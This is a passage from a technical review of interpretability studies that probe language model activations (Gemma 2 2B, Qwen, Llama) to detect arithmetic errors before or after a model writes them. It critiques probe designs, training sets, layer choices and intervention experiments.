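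The training data may explain why this result differs from Sun and colleagues'. Gemma 7B wrote the correct first digit in 97% of ordinary sums, so a probe trained on such sums can score well by learning to read the written digit. Such a probe will be wrong whenever the model is. That shortcut scores worse on the balanced training set, so training favours any information that distinguishes the true digit from the written one.

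### Tests that would settle the question

The most direct test would train the probes on known values from the same 560 sums instead of the activation: the six operand digits, the digit Gemma wrote, and the probability it assigned to each possible digit. If these probes also reached 90%, the original result could be explained without any further trace of the correct answer. If they fell well short, the activation would have to contain more than these values. Measuring accuracy on the wrong answers alone, separately for answers that are too high and too low, would also show how much the probes gain from guessing a neighbouring digit.

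Finding the correct digit in the activations would not show that the model can use it. Testing that requires an intervention. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried one for written errors, adding activations from higher layers, where the correct sum is readable, to the residual stream in lower layers. The models then detected arithmetic errors much better. A similar experiment on Gemma could strengthen only the directions that the true-digit probe reads, without supplying the answer, and test whether the model changes 898 to 798.

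Sun and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues as further evidence that models encode correct answers they do not give, but Orgad and colleagues use "encode" in a weaker sense. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used an error probe to pick the one it scored as most likely to be right. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of trivia question, including ones that Mistral 7B mostly answered wrongly. Their probe only had to recognise a correct answer that the model had already written, whereas a probe at the equals sign has to produce the correct digit before the model has written any of its answer.

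### Precision of the number code and wrong answers

If wrong answers come from partial, noisy information, the model should represent the result less precisely when it is about to make a mistake. Štefánik and colleagues looked for this with their sine-wave probe, which they trained at each layer to predict the correct result of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was less accurate on calculations the model went on to get wrong. They suggest that whether a model answers correctly may depend on how well it maintains the wave pattern.

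The probe used by Štefánik and colleagues tests for the correct result, so its accuracy could drop either because the activation encodes that result less precisely or because it clearly encodes a wrong number. Testing how well a probe can read the number the model actually writes would separate the two explanations. The researchers also plotted the final activations of Llama 3 1B and found clearer waves for addition than for multiplication, which the model does less well. However, the two operations may differ in other ways.

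They also counted how often a probe in at least one layer found the correct result when the model's answer was wrong. This happened in 56.8% of wrong subtractions, 26.3% of wrong multiplications and 94.4% of wrong divisions. The subtraction figure comes from very few errors, since the model got 99.8% of subtractions right. The model got only 5.9% of divisions right, so it may have failed at those for reasons other than imprecise calculation. Multiplication, with 90.4% accuracy, is the most informative case, and for wrong multiplications the probes usually did not find the correct result in any layer. But the probe had to identify a whole number up to 999, which is much harder than choosing one of eight digits.

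The estimated result generally moved closer to the correct one from layer to layer, but some layers made it worse. Štefánik and colleagues therefore tried removing layers where a correct result often disappeared, one at a time. Removing layer 4 raised accuracy on multiplication from 90.38% to 92.91%, but removing either of two other layers did not help. On division, all three removals reduced errors, by 27% to 64%. They caution that the earlier layers held very few correct results, which limits the method's use.

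A more targeted experiment moved the activation towards the expected code. For each number $y$, they constructed a vector $e_y$ that the probe would read as $y$. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they replaced its activation $h$ with

$$h' = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\,e_y,$$

where $y$ is the correct result and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original activation remains. Across three models, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors, depending on the layer.

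The experiment shows that later layers can use the code the probe learned. It is much weaker evidence that the correct answer was already present, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose $e_y$. They also reported results for the best value of $\alpha$ in each layer, which makes the gains look larger than a fixed value would. One could test precision itself by sharpening the code for whatever number the activation already represents and checking whether errors fall.

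Kadlčík and colleagues came closer to that test when they adjusted the four number embeddings that their probe misread in Llama 3 1B. Their addition test used operands from 1 to 499, a range that included only one of these numbers, 4. About 0.4% of the possible pairs contain a 4, but 4.6% of the model's addition errors had 4 as an operand. Subtraction showed no such link. Three of the misread numbers were in range and appear in about 0.6% of possible pairs, but only 0.39% of the errors involved them.

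The adjustment reduced errors in addition and cut the error rate on affected multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is better evidence that precision matters than the steering experiment is, because the adjustment used only each number's value, not the answer to any calculation. However, it covered only four numbers in one small model, and it concerns how precisely the model represents input numbers, before it has computed any result.

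## How an error detector is built and trained

An error detector has an easier task than a probe for the correct digit. When Gemma is about to answer 327+471= with 898, the detector only has to output "wrong", which it may be able to do without finding the correct first digit, 7. Sun and colleagues built five detectors. Three read the written digit and the correct digit separately and compare the readings. The other two learn directly from examples labelled "correct" or "wrong".

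### Collecting right and wrong sums

Sun and colleagues prompted Gemma to answer in the form x+y=z without explanation, gave it two solved examples, and then gave it two new numbers to add. Gemma therefore copies both operands and writes an equals sign before the result, and the detectors read the activation at that equals sign. The solved examples mainly keep the format stable and hardly affect detection. The best detector was 94.6% accurate with no examples in the prompt, 95.8% with one and 95.4% with two.

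There are 320,400 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000. Sun and colleagues ran nearly all of them, so the 3,329 mistakes they found are close to all that Gemma makes on this task. All but one of these mistakes involve the hundreds digit, and only 537 involve the ones digit, so the correct/wrong label depends almost entirely on the hundreds digit. A label based on that digit would be of little use for a model that mostly gets the last digit wrong.

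A detector that always answers "correct" would be right on 99% of these sums, but on only half of the balanced set of 800. To build that set, Sun and colleagues grouped the sums by the hundreds digit that Gemma wrote, from 2 to 9, and drew 100 sums from each group, including both right and wrong answers.

If Gemma's 9s were wrong much more often than its 3s, a detector could do well just by using the digit Gemma wrote. Grouping by digit limits this shortcut, but removes it completely only if half the answers in each group are wrong, which the sampling procedure as described does not guarantee. The final 800 sums contain about 400 errors, roughly an eighth of those available, so the set could have been larger.

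The detectors use the same split as the digit probes, with 560 sums for training and 240 for testing. Each layer has its own detector, trained from scratch for 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums. The longest training run took an hour on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

Each test sum is worth 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, which makes small differences between detectors unreliable.

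### The five detectors

Each separate pair consists of two digit probes of the same type, either circular, logistic or MLP. One probe has learned to predict the digit that Gemma writes, $\hat y_{\text{out}}$, and its partner has learned to predict the digit of the true sum, $\hat y_{\text{true}}$. The detector flags a sum when the two predictions differ:

$$\text{flag} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y_{\text{out}} \neq \hat y_{\text{true}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

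A circular probe outputs a continuous value, so the detector has to round it to a digit before comparing.

The digit probes need labels, but Sun and colleagues point out that comparing their outputs needs no supervision and works with any existing digit probes. Labels that give the written digit and the true digit for every training sum also show which sums are wrong, so a pair of probes requires at least as much labelling as a detector trained directly on errors. The advantage of the pair is that it also suggests the correct digit.

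A pair of probes can still catch an error when one of them misreads a digit. If Gemma is about to write 898 and the true-digit probe reads 6 instead of 7, the pair still flags the sum because 6 differs from 8. The pair misses the error only if both probes give the same digit. On a correct sum, a misreading by either probe causes a false alarm.

If two probes are each 92% accurate and make their errors independently, both will be right on only about 85% of the correct sums. Even if the pair flagged every wrong sum, its overall accuracy would be about 92%. A pair can do better if its probes tend to make the same misreadings, or if their errors fall mostly on wrong sums and still leave the two digits different.

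The joint circular detector trains two circular probes together on the correct/wrong label. In the preprint, the formula is

$$\theta_1 = \text{atan2}(w_1\cdot h,\ w_2\cdot h), \quad \theta_2 = \text{atan2}(w_3\cdot h,\ w_4\cdot h), \quad p(\text{correct}\mid h) = \sigma(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

This formula has a problem if the two angles represent the written digit and the true digit. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle, or 0.63 radians. For a true digit of 7, the formula gives these scores:

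| Written digit | $\theta_1-\theta_2$ | Score for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (wrong) | −0.63 | 0.35 |
| 7 (correct) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 (wrong) | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The correct answer should score close to 1, but it scores 0.5, between the scores of the two errors. A single threshold can separate it from the 6 or from the 8, but not from both. When used to compare digits, the formula could therefore detect only one kind of error, either invented carries or missed carries.

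A score that doesn't depend on the sign of the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$, such as its cosine, would work. The cosine is 1 when the digits match and at most 0.81 when they differ, so a threshold of 0.9 separates all matches from all mismatches.

However, training does not force the two angles to represent digits. The detector can use any four weight vectors that usually make $\theta_1$ larger than $\theta_2$ when Gemma is right. For example, if $\theta_2$ stays near 180 degrees, the detector is linear, because it only checks which side of a straight line the first projection falls on. Good results from the joint detector are therefore weak evidence that it compares digits on a circle. The code may use a symmetric difference that the formula leaves out.

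The last detector is a single MLP that learns the correct/wrong label without reference to digits. It has the same form as the MLP digit probe, with 512 hidden units, but it outputs two scores instead of ten, one for "correct" and one for "wrong".

In the late layers, most detectors exceeded 90% accuracy and some approached 95%. Sun and colleagues chose the single MLP at layer 25 as the best configuration for their later attempts to correct mistakes.

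Their list omits the simplest candidate, a single logistic regression trained on the correct/wrong label. The logistic detector they tested is a pair of probes, each of which first predicts a digit. A single regression would have to detect the error with one weighted sum, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this to be hard.

### Why one weighted sum cannot compare two digits

Let $a$ be the digit Gemma is about to write and $b$ the true digit. Suppose that each digit contributes its own vector to the activation, so that

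$$h = u_a + v_b + \text{other information unrelated to the error}.$$

A linear detector computes $w\cdot h$ plus a constant. Leaving aside the unrelated information, its score is the sum of one term that depends only on $a$ and one that depends only on $b$:

$$s(a,b) = f(a) + g(b) + c.$$

Now take two different digits, such as 7 and 8, and add up the scores for the two matches. The total contains $f(7)$, $f(8)$, $g(7)$ and $g(8)$ once each, along with $2c$. The two mismatches contain exactly the same terms, so in general

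$$s(a,a) + s(b,b) = s(a,b) + s(b,a).$$

No threshold $t$ can separate errors from correct answers. If every error scored above $t$ and every correct answer below it, the scores of the two mismatches would total more than $2t$ and those of the two matches less than $2t$, but the two totals are equal. If the four combinations of 7 and 8 are equally common, a linear detector can get at most three of them right, so its accuracy is at most 75%.

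The argument holds for circles as well as for lines, because it makes no assumption about where the vectors $u_a$ and $v_b$ lie. But it assumes that errors occur in both directions. If Gemma sometimes added an unneeded carry but never missed a needed one, every wrong digit it wrote would be too high. A score that rises with the written digit and falls with the true digit could then separate errors from correct answers.

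A separate pair avoids the problem because each probe commits to one digit before the comparison, and choosing the highest of several scores is a nonlinear step. The single MLP can make the comparison with its hidden units. If both digits lie on perfect circles, one unit could compute

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(36(a-7)°) + \cos(36(b-7)°) - 1.9\big).$$

The two cosines add up to 2 when both digits are 7, and to at most 1.81 otherwise. The unit therefore outputs 0.1 for a pair of 7s and zero for every other combination. Eight of the MLP's 512 units, one for each possible hundreds digit, would be enough to recognise every match. It is unknown whether the trained MLP does anything like this.

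### Signals that a linear detector can use

A single linear detector can still work if the activation encodes more than the two separate digits. For example, the model might add the same vector to the activation whenever the digits disagree, or whenever it is close to outputting a different digit. A weighted sum can detect that vector without comparing the digits.

Yuan and colleagues found that a linear detector was enough to detect final-answer errors. On 100 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, logistic regression had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.955, an MLP with 256 hidden units had 0.944, and a random forest of 100 decision trees had 0.893. The gap between 0.955 and 0.944 means little with so few examples, but the MLP had no visible advantage. The result does not show whether a linear detector is also enough at the equals sign, because a detector for failed solutions may pick up general signs of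 difficulty.

A closer test comes from Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, who gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so that every activation followed a correct beginning. They then trained logistic probes on the final layer just before the fifth digit of the result, with a balanced dataset for each target:

| What the logistic probe predicts | Accuracy |
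|---|---|
| The digit the model writes | 98.81% |
| The correct digit | 94.85% |
| The carry into this column | 96.84% |
| Whether the written digit is correct | 82.41% |

A linear classifier can therefore read either digit from the same activations much more reliably than it can tell whether the two agree. At 82%, the correctness probe is still well above chance, which suggests that it detects some signal. Wen and colleagues think this signal is how close the model is to the boundary between two digits.

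They describe the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. It is the total of the columns to the right, scaled so that each unit stands for one carry. For the hundreds digit of 327+471, the tens column adds up to 9 and the ones column to 8, so the potential is

$$\Phi = \frac{9}{10} + \frac{8}{100} = 0.98.$$

The correct carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$, in this case 0. Wen and colleagues propose that the model has only a noisy estimate of $\Phi$ and rounds it down. A small upward error would turn 0.98 into more than 1, and the model would write 898. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of an error is

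$$P(\text{error}\mid\Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers invented ones. With the value fitted to Qwen3-4B, $\sigma\approx0.05$, a potential of 0.98 would produce an invented carry about a third of the time, and a potential of 0.5 almost never would.

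Qwen's off-by-one errors roughly follow this curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.80, and become much more common near whole numbers. Wen and colleagues also pushed four activations along the direction that separates two neighbouring carries. The two wrong cases changed to the correct digit after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3, while the two correct cases changed only at about 0.5. This is consistent with the errors lying near a boundary, though four examples are very few.

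Wen and colleagues conclude from the 82% result that the activations contain no sharp error flag, only a gradual increase in ambiguity. A linear probe isn't enough to support that conclusion, because it would have trouble telling whether the two digits matched even if the activation held both clearly. If an MLP trained on the same correctness labels did much better than 82%, that would show that the activations contain clearer information about errors than a linear probe can extract.

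Closeness to a boundary may also explain some of the Gemma detectors' success. In about one in ten of the sums in Sun and colleagues' dataset, the tens digits add up to exactly 9, as in 327+471, which puts the carry potential between 0.90 and 1.08. In Baeumel and colleagues' tests, the larger Gemma 7B made nearly all of its first-digit mistakes on such sums.

Suppose Gemma 2 2B makes mistakes only on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. A detector that flagged every such sum would catch all the errors and wrongly flag about 9% of the correct sums, for an accuracy of about 95% on a balanced set. It would match the accuracy of the best reported detector without using information about the digit Gemma was going to output.

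The detectors perform near chance in the early layers, where probes can already read the operands. This counts somewhat against the explanation that the detectors only recognise difficult sums, although a detector at those layers would still have to learn to add the tens digits. A cleaner test would draw the correct sums from the same difficult group as the wrong ones. A detector that had learned only to recognise difficult sums would then perform at chance.

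### Classifying the computation instead of the activation

Each detector described so far reads one activation. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) instead classify a map of how the model arrived at its next token. They tested this method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

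Each layer of Llama contains a small neural network whose internal values are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a transcoder, a network trained to produce the same output from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Their transcoders have 131,072 features per layer, and at most 128 can be active for a given token. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.

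An algorithm then works backwards from the model's most likely next tokens to find which features and input tokens influenced them. This produces an attribution graph, a network whose links show how strongly one component affected another. After discarding the weakest components, Zhao and colleagues summarise the graph in a list of numbers. These include how many features are active in each layer, how strong they are, how densely they are connected and how certain the next-token prediction is. A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learns to predict from this list whether the step is wrong.

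Zhao and colleagues created the training data by having Llama solve arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers and three to ten operations. A larger Llama model judged each written step, and a program checked whether the remaining expression still had the right value. The researchers kept only the steps on which both methods agreed, and discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution. This left 155,434 steps, of which 1.2% were wrong.

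"Wrong" has a broader meaning here than in the Gemma experiments. In one example, Llama was evaluating 7×((5+9)+7). After computing 5+9=14, it wrote 7×14=98. The multiplication is correct, but the model should have added 7 to 14 first. A detector that compares the written digits with the true product would find no error in this step.

On held-out arithmetic steps, CRV had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method, which uses the model's raw next-token scores. A logistic probe and an MLP probe on the activations each had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance.

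These low figures are consistent with the results for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a step, which can dilute a signal that is present mainly at the equals sign. They also tried the last token, with slightly worse results, but by then the model has already written its answer. Their probes also had to recognise a wider range of errors. The comparison shows that CRV works much better than two simple probes on this task, but not how well a probe at the equals sign would do.

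CRV normally uses the graph at the end of a step, so it detects errors that the model has already written. When Zhao and colleagues instead used the graph at the last token before the step, the AUROC fell to 0.86. The graph therefore contains some information about an error before the model writes the calculation.

The shape of the graph contributed less than the strength and influence of its features. Removing the measures of connection and path length lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the measures of feature strength and influence lowered it to 0.88. Logistic regression on the full list of graph measurements reached 0.895. A linear classifier can do well here because the earlier processing has already turned the model's computation into measurements that relate more directly to errors.

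The graph can point to a possible cause of an error. In the example with 7×14, CRV flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the flag to an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14+7=21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. They also report repairing one other arithmetic error by strengthening a feature. These two selected cases show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

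CRV would also be hard to use as an everyday checker. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones, which at the 1.2% error rate means about 32 false alarms for every real error it catches. It also transfers poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on word problems had an AUROC of only 0.55 on the arithmetic expressions, though one trained on all three of the study's tasks reached 0.91. CRV needs far more computation than a probe because it requires a trained transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues therefore present it as a research tool for studying why a step fails.

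## The layer and token position at which errors become detectable

The best detectors for isolated sums in Gemma are about 95% accurate in the late layers and near chance in the early ones. The layer at which a detector starts to work depends on whether the wrong result is already in the text. If the model is about to write the wrong answer 898 after 327+471=, it has to compute a result before there is any wrong digit to detect. If 898 is already in the text, its digits are available from the first layer on. Detection also depends on the token, because the activations at the equals sign, at the digits of the result and at the end of a solution contain different information.

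### Forthcoming errors in Gemma 2 2B

On isolated sums, the accuracy of the detectors that Sun and colleagues trained improves with depth and is highest in the last few layers. On steps in written solutions, accuracy stays at or near chance until about layer 15, then rises sharply and levels off between 80% and 90% in the final layers.

The digit probes improve over the same layers. In written solutions, their accuracy at predicting the digit Gemma is about to write rises steeply between layers 15 and 20. The logistic and MLP probes end at about 92% and the circular probe at about 85%. Probes for the true digit level off at 80% to 90% in the last three or four layers.

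Each layer of a model like Gemma has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, followed by an MLP block (unrelated to the MLP probe), which transforms each token's vector separately. Sun and colleagues explain the late rise with an account from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) and Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in which the last MLP blocks compute the result of a calculation. Before those blocks run, the activation at the equals sign can contain both operands but little about the result, so a detector has almost nothing to compare.

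The curves fit this account but do not test it, because a probe shows where information is readable and not which component produced it.

The sharp rise after layer 15 also doesn't mean that the information appears suddenly. Take a detector that compares two digit probes, one for the written digit and one for the true digit. Suppose there are eight possible digits, each probe is right with probability $p$, and the probes' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other seven digits. On a balanced set, the accuracy of the pair is then

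$$\frac12 + \frac12\left(\frac{8p-1}{7}\right)^2.$$

| Accuracy of each digit probe | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (chance) | 50% |
| 30% | 52% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 89% |

The detector's accuracy depends on the square of the probes' accuracy, so two probes that are right 30% of the time, more than twice the chance rate, make a detector that is barely better than a coin toss. If the digit probes improved steadily, the detector's accuracy would therefore stay nearly flat for a long stretch and then rise steeply.

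Sun and colleagues' preferred detector uses activations from layer 25, so it can run only when Gemma has almost finished processing the equals sign. It still flags a sum as wrong before Gemma outputs the first digit, but stopping the model at that point saves hardly any computation.

### A usable definition of the reliable layer

"The layer at which errors become detectable" needs a definition that does not depend on the eye. The highest-scoring layer is a poor choice, since its lead over the others may be luck and it does not show where the signal begins. A better choice is the first layer whose confidence interval lies above the baseline, provided that the intervals of all later layers do too:

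$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : L_k > b \ \text{ for every layer } k \ge \ell\}, \qquad L_k = a_k - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n}}.$$

Here $a_k$ is the detector's accuracy at layer $k$ on $n$ test cases, $L_k$ is the lower end of its 95% interval, and $b$ is the baseline, which is 50% on a balanced set.

The condition on later layers guards against choosing a layer where the detector cleared the baseline by chance. A useless detector has about a 2.5% chance of clearing the baseline at any one layer, so if 26 layers were independent, it would have a 48% chance of doing so at one or more of them. Neighbouring layers are not independent, because each only adds an update to the one before. This makes a chance result less likely, but one that does occur can last for several layers.

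To clear the baseline, a detector must get at least 136 of the 240 isolated test sums right (57%). Sun and colleagues' written solutions provide 685 steps, a fifth of them for testing, and the detector must get 80 of those 137 right (58%). By the formula above, a pair reaches 58% only when each of its digit probes is right nearly half the time. Accuracy rises sharply after about layer 15, so the reliable layer for written solutions is probably only a little deeper than that.

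"Reliable" here means reliably better than chance. A detector that is right 58% of the time can meet that standard, but few people would want to use it. Setting $b$ to 0.8 raises the required accuracy to 80%, and the layer identified will be deeper.

### Written errors

A wrong value in the text leaves a readable trace much earlier. Goel and colleagues planted such values in multi-step solutions and probed the last token of the text that followed. In every model, AUROC was 0.500 at the embedding layer. One layer later it had jumped by 0.38 to 0.41, which is roughly four fifths of the total rise. It peaked in the middle of the network:

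| Model | Best layer | Depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 of 28 | 39% | 0.985 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 19 of 36 | 53% | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22 of 36 | 61% | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard mode | 23 of 36 | 64% | 0.990 |

The clean and the corrupted text in each pair end with the same prompt, so the last token has the same embedding in both, and no probe could tell them apart there. The jump shows only that one layer of attention is enough to bring information about the earlier text to the last token, and that information could be as simple as which digits the text contains. The 0.500 therefore does not support Goel and colleagues' conclusion that the signal comes from computation and not from the identity of the tokens.

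Averaging the activations over all tokens also produces results that support the simpler explanation. Goel and colleagues found that AUROC with this method was already about 0.91 at the embedding layer. The model has not processed anything at that layer, which conflicts with their explanation that the signal comes from tokens after the model has processed the error. An average of embeddings mostly reflects how often each token appears in the text, so it can register an extra zero in a value that is ten times too large.

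The score of about 0.9 at the next layer may therefore reflect the same surface information. The rise to about 0.99 in the middle layers is better evidence that the model relates the value to the calculation. Goel and colleagues tested their probes on unseen types of mistake only at the best layers, so we can't assume the good results also hold at layer 1.

The peaks are too flat to locate precisely. In another run of the same study, the best layer for Qwen2.5-3B moved from 22 to 26, while its AUROC changed only from 0.994 to 0.995. Goel and colleagues also suggest that the peak moves deeper as models get larger. But their largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, peaks earlier than any of the Qwen models, so the peak's depth may depend on model family rather than size.

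A model can check a written number in its early layers because it does not have to produce that number. Attention can compare the number's digits with other numbers in the text before the late MLP blocks run. But the model needs the correct number for this comparison. To detect that 5+8=16 is wrong, it needs 13, which it may not have computed by that point.

### How small models check a written sum

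Bertolazzi and colleagues studied this problem in four models: Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a related model specialised in mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini. The models judged solutions that each contained an equation (such as 5+8=13) and a conclusion (such as "Jane has 13 apples"). Each prompt ended with "The above reasoning is", and the model had to add a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers created errors by putting a wrong two-digit number in the equation, the conclusion or both.

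They then looked for the circuit behind the verdict, the small set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that accounts for it. The standard tool is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a flawed solution and save its activations. They then run it on the correct solution, replace one activation with the saved version, and measure how far the verdict moves towards "invalid".

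Repeating this for every connection is expensive, so Bertolazzi and colleagues used an approximation called edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a swap from a gradient:

$$\text{score} = \left|\,(z_{\text{flawed}} - z_{\text{correct}})\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}\,\right|.$$

In this formula, $z$ is the activation that passes along a connection, and $P$ is the difference between the model's scores for "valid" and "invalid". The researchers added connections in order of score until the circuit alone reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's value of $P$. For each of eight problem templates, 100 to 900 connections (less than 0.1% of the total) were enough.

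In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuit that generalised across templates had 245 connections for errors in the equation and 53 for errors in the conclusion. The two circuits shared 49 connections, so the model seems to use much the same mechanism for both. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the number in the conclusion.

The attention heads in that region show what the circuit does. A head assigns each earlier token a weight, which sets how much information the head takes from that token. Head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B assigns a high weight when a digit in the conclusion matches the corresponding digit in the equation's result. If the equation has 16 and the conclusion has 13, the weight is high between the two 1s and low between the 3 and the 6. If both wrongly have 16, both weights are high, as they would be in a correct solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues call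 heads like this one consistency heads.

A check of this kind should miss an error that appears in both places, and all four models mostly did:

| Model | Error in equation only | Same error in both places | Layers with consistency heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% | 12–13 of 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% | 13 of 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% | 4–10 of 28 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% | 10–16 of 32 |

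Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the model correctly judged both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart, so a model that called every solution valid would score 0%.

To test whether the heads cause the failure, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran the models on solutions with the same error in both places. They replaced the attention weights of two to six consistency heads with weights from a solution in which only the equation was wrong. All four models then detected the errors much more often. However, they also multiplied the new weights by 3.1 to 3.4, which put them well outside their normal range. The experiment shows that a few heads can control whether a model detects an error, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

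The models add these numbers correctly, using circuits that are mostly in higher layers, where linear probes can also decode the correct sum. This evidence from interventions also supports the account that Sun and colleagues rely on.

Each layer can read only what the layer below produced at earlier tokens. If a sum first becomes readable at layer 22, it can affect later tokens only in the layers above 22. The comparison in layers 12 and 13 therefore cannot use it, even though the equation comes before the conclusion.

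To work around this in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit the model is predicting the second, so the late activation should contain the 3 of 13. The intervention makes that 3 available where the text has a 6. They report that accuracy on repeated errors, initially about 12%, improved by around 81%, with no marked loss on errors in the equation alone. Similar interventions helped the mathematical Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini significantly and Llama-3.2-3B modestly.

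Depth does not explain all the differences between the models. In Phi-3-Mini, the correct sum is partly readable in the middle layers, and the model detects repeated errors best of the four. But the mathematical Qwen model also has moderate probe accuracy in its middle layers, and it detects them worst. Encoding the correct sum early is apparently not enough to detect these errors if the attention heads compare only the written digits.

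The experiments covered single-digit additions in models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, and larger models may check sums differently. If the pattern holds, a probe in a middle layer could detect mismatched numbers but miss a wrong sum that the rest of the solution repeats. A probe in a higher layer would be more likely to catch it.

### Final-answer errors

For solutions that end in a wrong answer, Yuan and colleagues write that the signal concentrates at 70% to 85% of the network's depth. Their own list of best layers does not bear this out:

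| Model | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 of 32 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 of 64 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 28 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 of 36 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64 of 80 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39 of 48 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 28 | 96% |

Only three of the nine models peak within the stated range; five peak earlier and one peaks later. Some of the spread could be noise, because Yuan and colleagues chose each layer by cross-validation on 100 solutions, with only 20 for testing in each fold. Even so, the table doesn't support starting with the upper layers in a new model.

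Two of these models also appear in the study by Goel and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer is 15 for written errors and 16 for final-answer errors. In Qwen2.5-3B, it is 22 or 26 for written errors, depending on the run, and 27 for final-answer errors. The depth of the best layer is not good evidence that the two kinds of error have different causes, although they may well have.

A wide spread across layers is less surprising for final answers than it would be for single sums. At the equals sign of a sum, an upcoming error depends on one calculation, which the model has to do before it produces the next token. By the end of a solution, the model has processed all the steps, and a probe could use any signal that tends to accompany failure, at whichever layer that signal is easiest to read.

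### Which token to read

Orgad and colleagues found that when a model answers in full sentences, probes detect errors better at the "exact answer tokens" than at the end of the answer. These are the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct, such as those of "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

In the incorrect equation 327+471=898 (the correct sum is 798), the exact answer tokens are the three digits of 898, and the equals sign is the last token before them. At the equals sign, a detector can flag the error before it appears in the text, but the activation has to contain information about both the digit the model is about to write and the correct digit. At the first 8, the written digit is already in the input, so the model has to compute only the correct one, but the wrong digit is then in the text and has to be replaced.

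Free-form solutions may not contain an equals sign, so Sun and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find the result in each step. They then read the activation at the token just before the result's first digit. This works for finished text, but while the model is still writing, a monitor cannot reliably identify that token until the first digit appears. The monitor could store the activation at every token and go back one position whenever the model writes a number, but it would then flag the error one token late.

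Reading even earlier, say at the end of the question, would work only if the model had computed its results by then. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this with problems such as A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?. The models wrote out a chain of steps that included B=5 and ended in A=6. For every token position $t$, layer $\ell$ and variable $v$, the researchers trained a linear probe on 10,000 problems to predict the variable's value, and tested it on 2,000 others. They dated each value by the first position at which a probe in any layer was more than 90% accurate:

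$$t^*(v) = \min\{t : \max_{\ell}\ \text{acc}(t,\ell,v) > 0.9\}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, every value that took at least one calculation and was needed for the answer passed this threshold only after the chain had begun. In the example, the value of B passed it in the step B=5, and the value of A passed it in the step A=6. Accuracy typically rose a few tokens before the number appeared in the text. The other eight models gave the same result on this type of problem.

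An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), came to a different conclusion. It reported that models solve single-step calculations before the chain begins. The best probe accuracies before the chain, for Qwen2.5-7B, show how much changed:

| Value to predict | Earlier version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| B, one calculation | 99.7% | 50.5% |
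| A, two calculations | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| A value not needed for the answer | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The most likely reason is that the 2026 version splits the data more strictly. An expression such as 2+3 never appears in both its training and test problems, whereas the earlier version required only that whole problems differ. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two digits have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would cover them many times over. A probe trained on the earlier split could therefore learn that activations containing 2 and 3 go with the label 5, even if the model had not added them. If the model had computed 5, its activation should resemble those for 1+4 closely enough for a probe to detect the value in a new sum.

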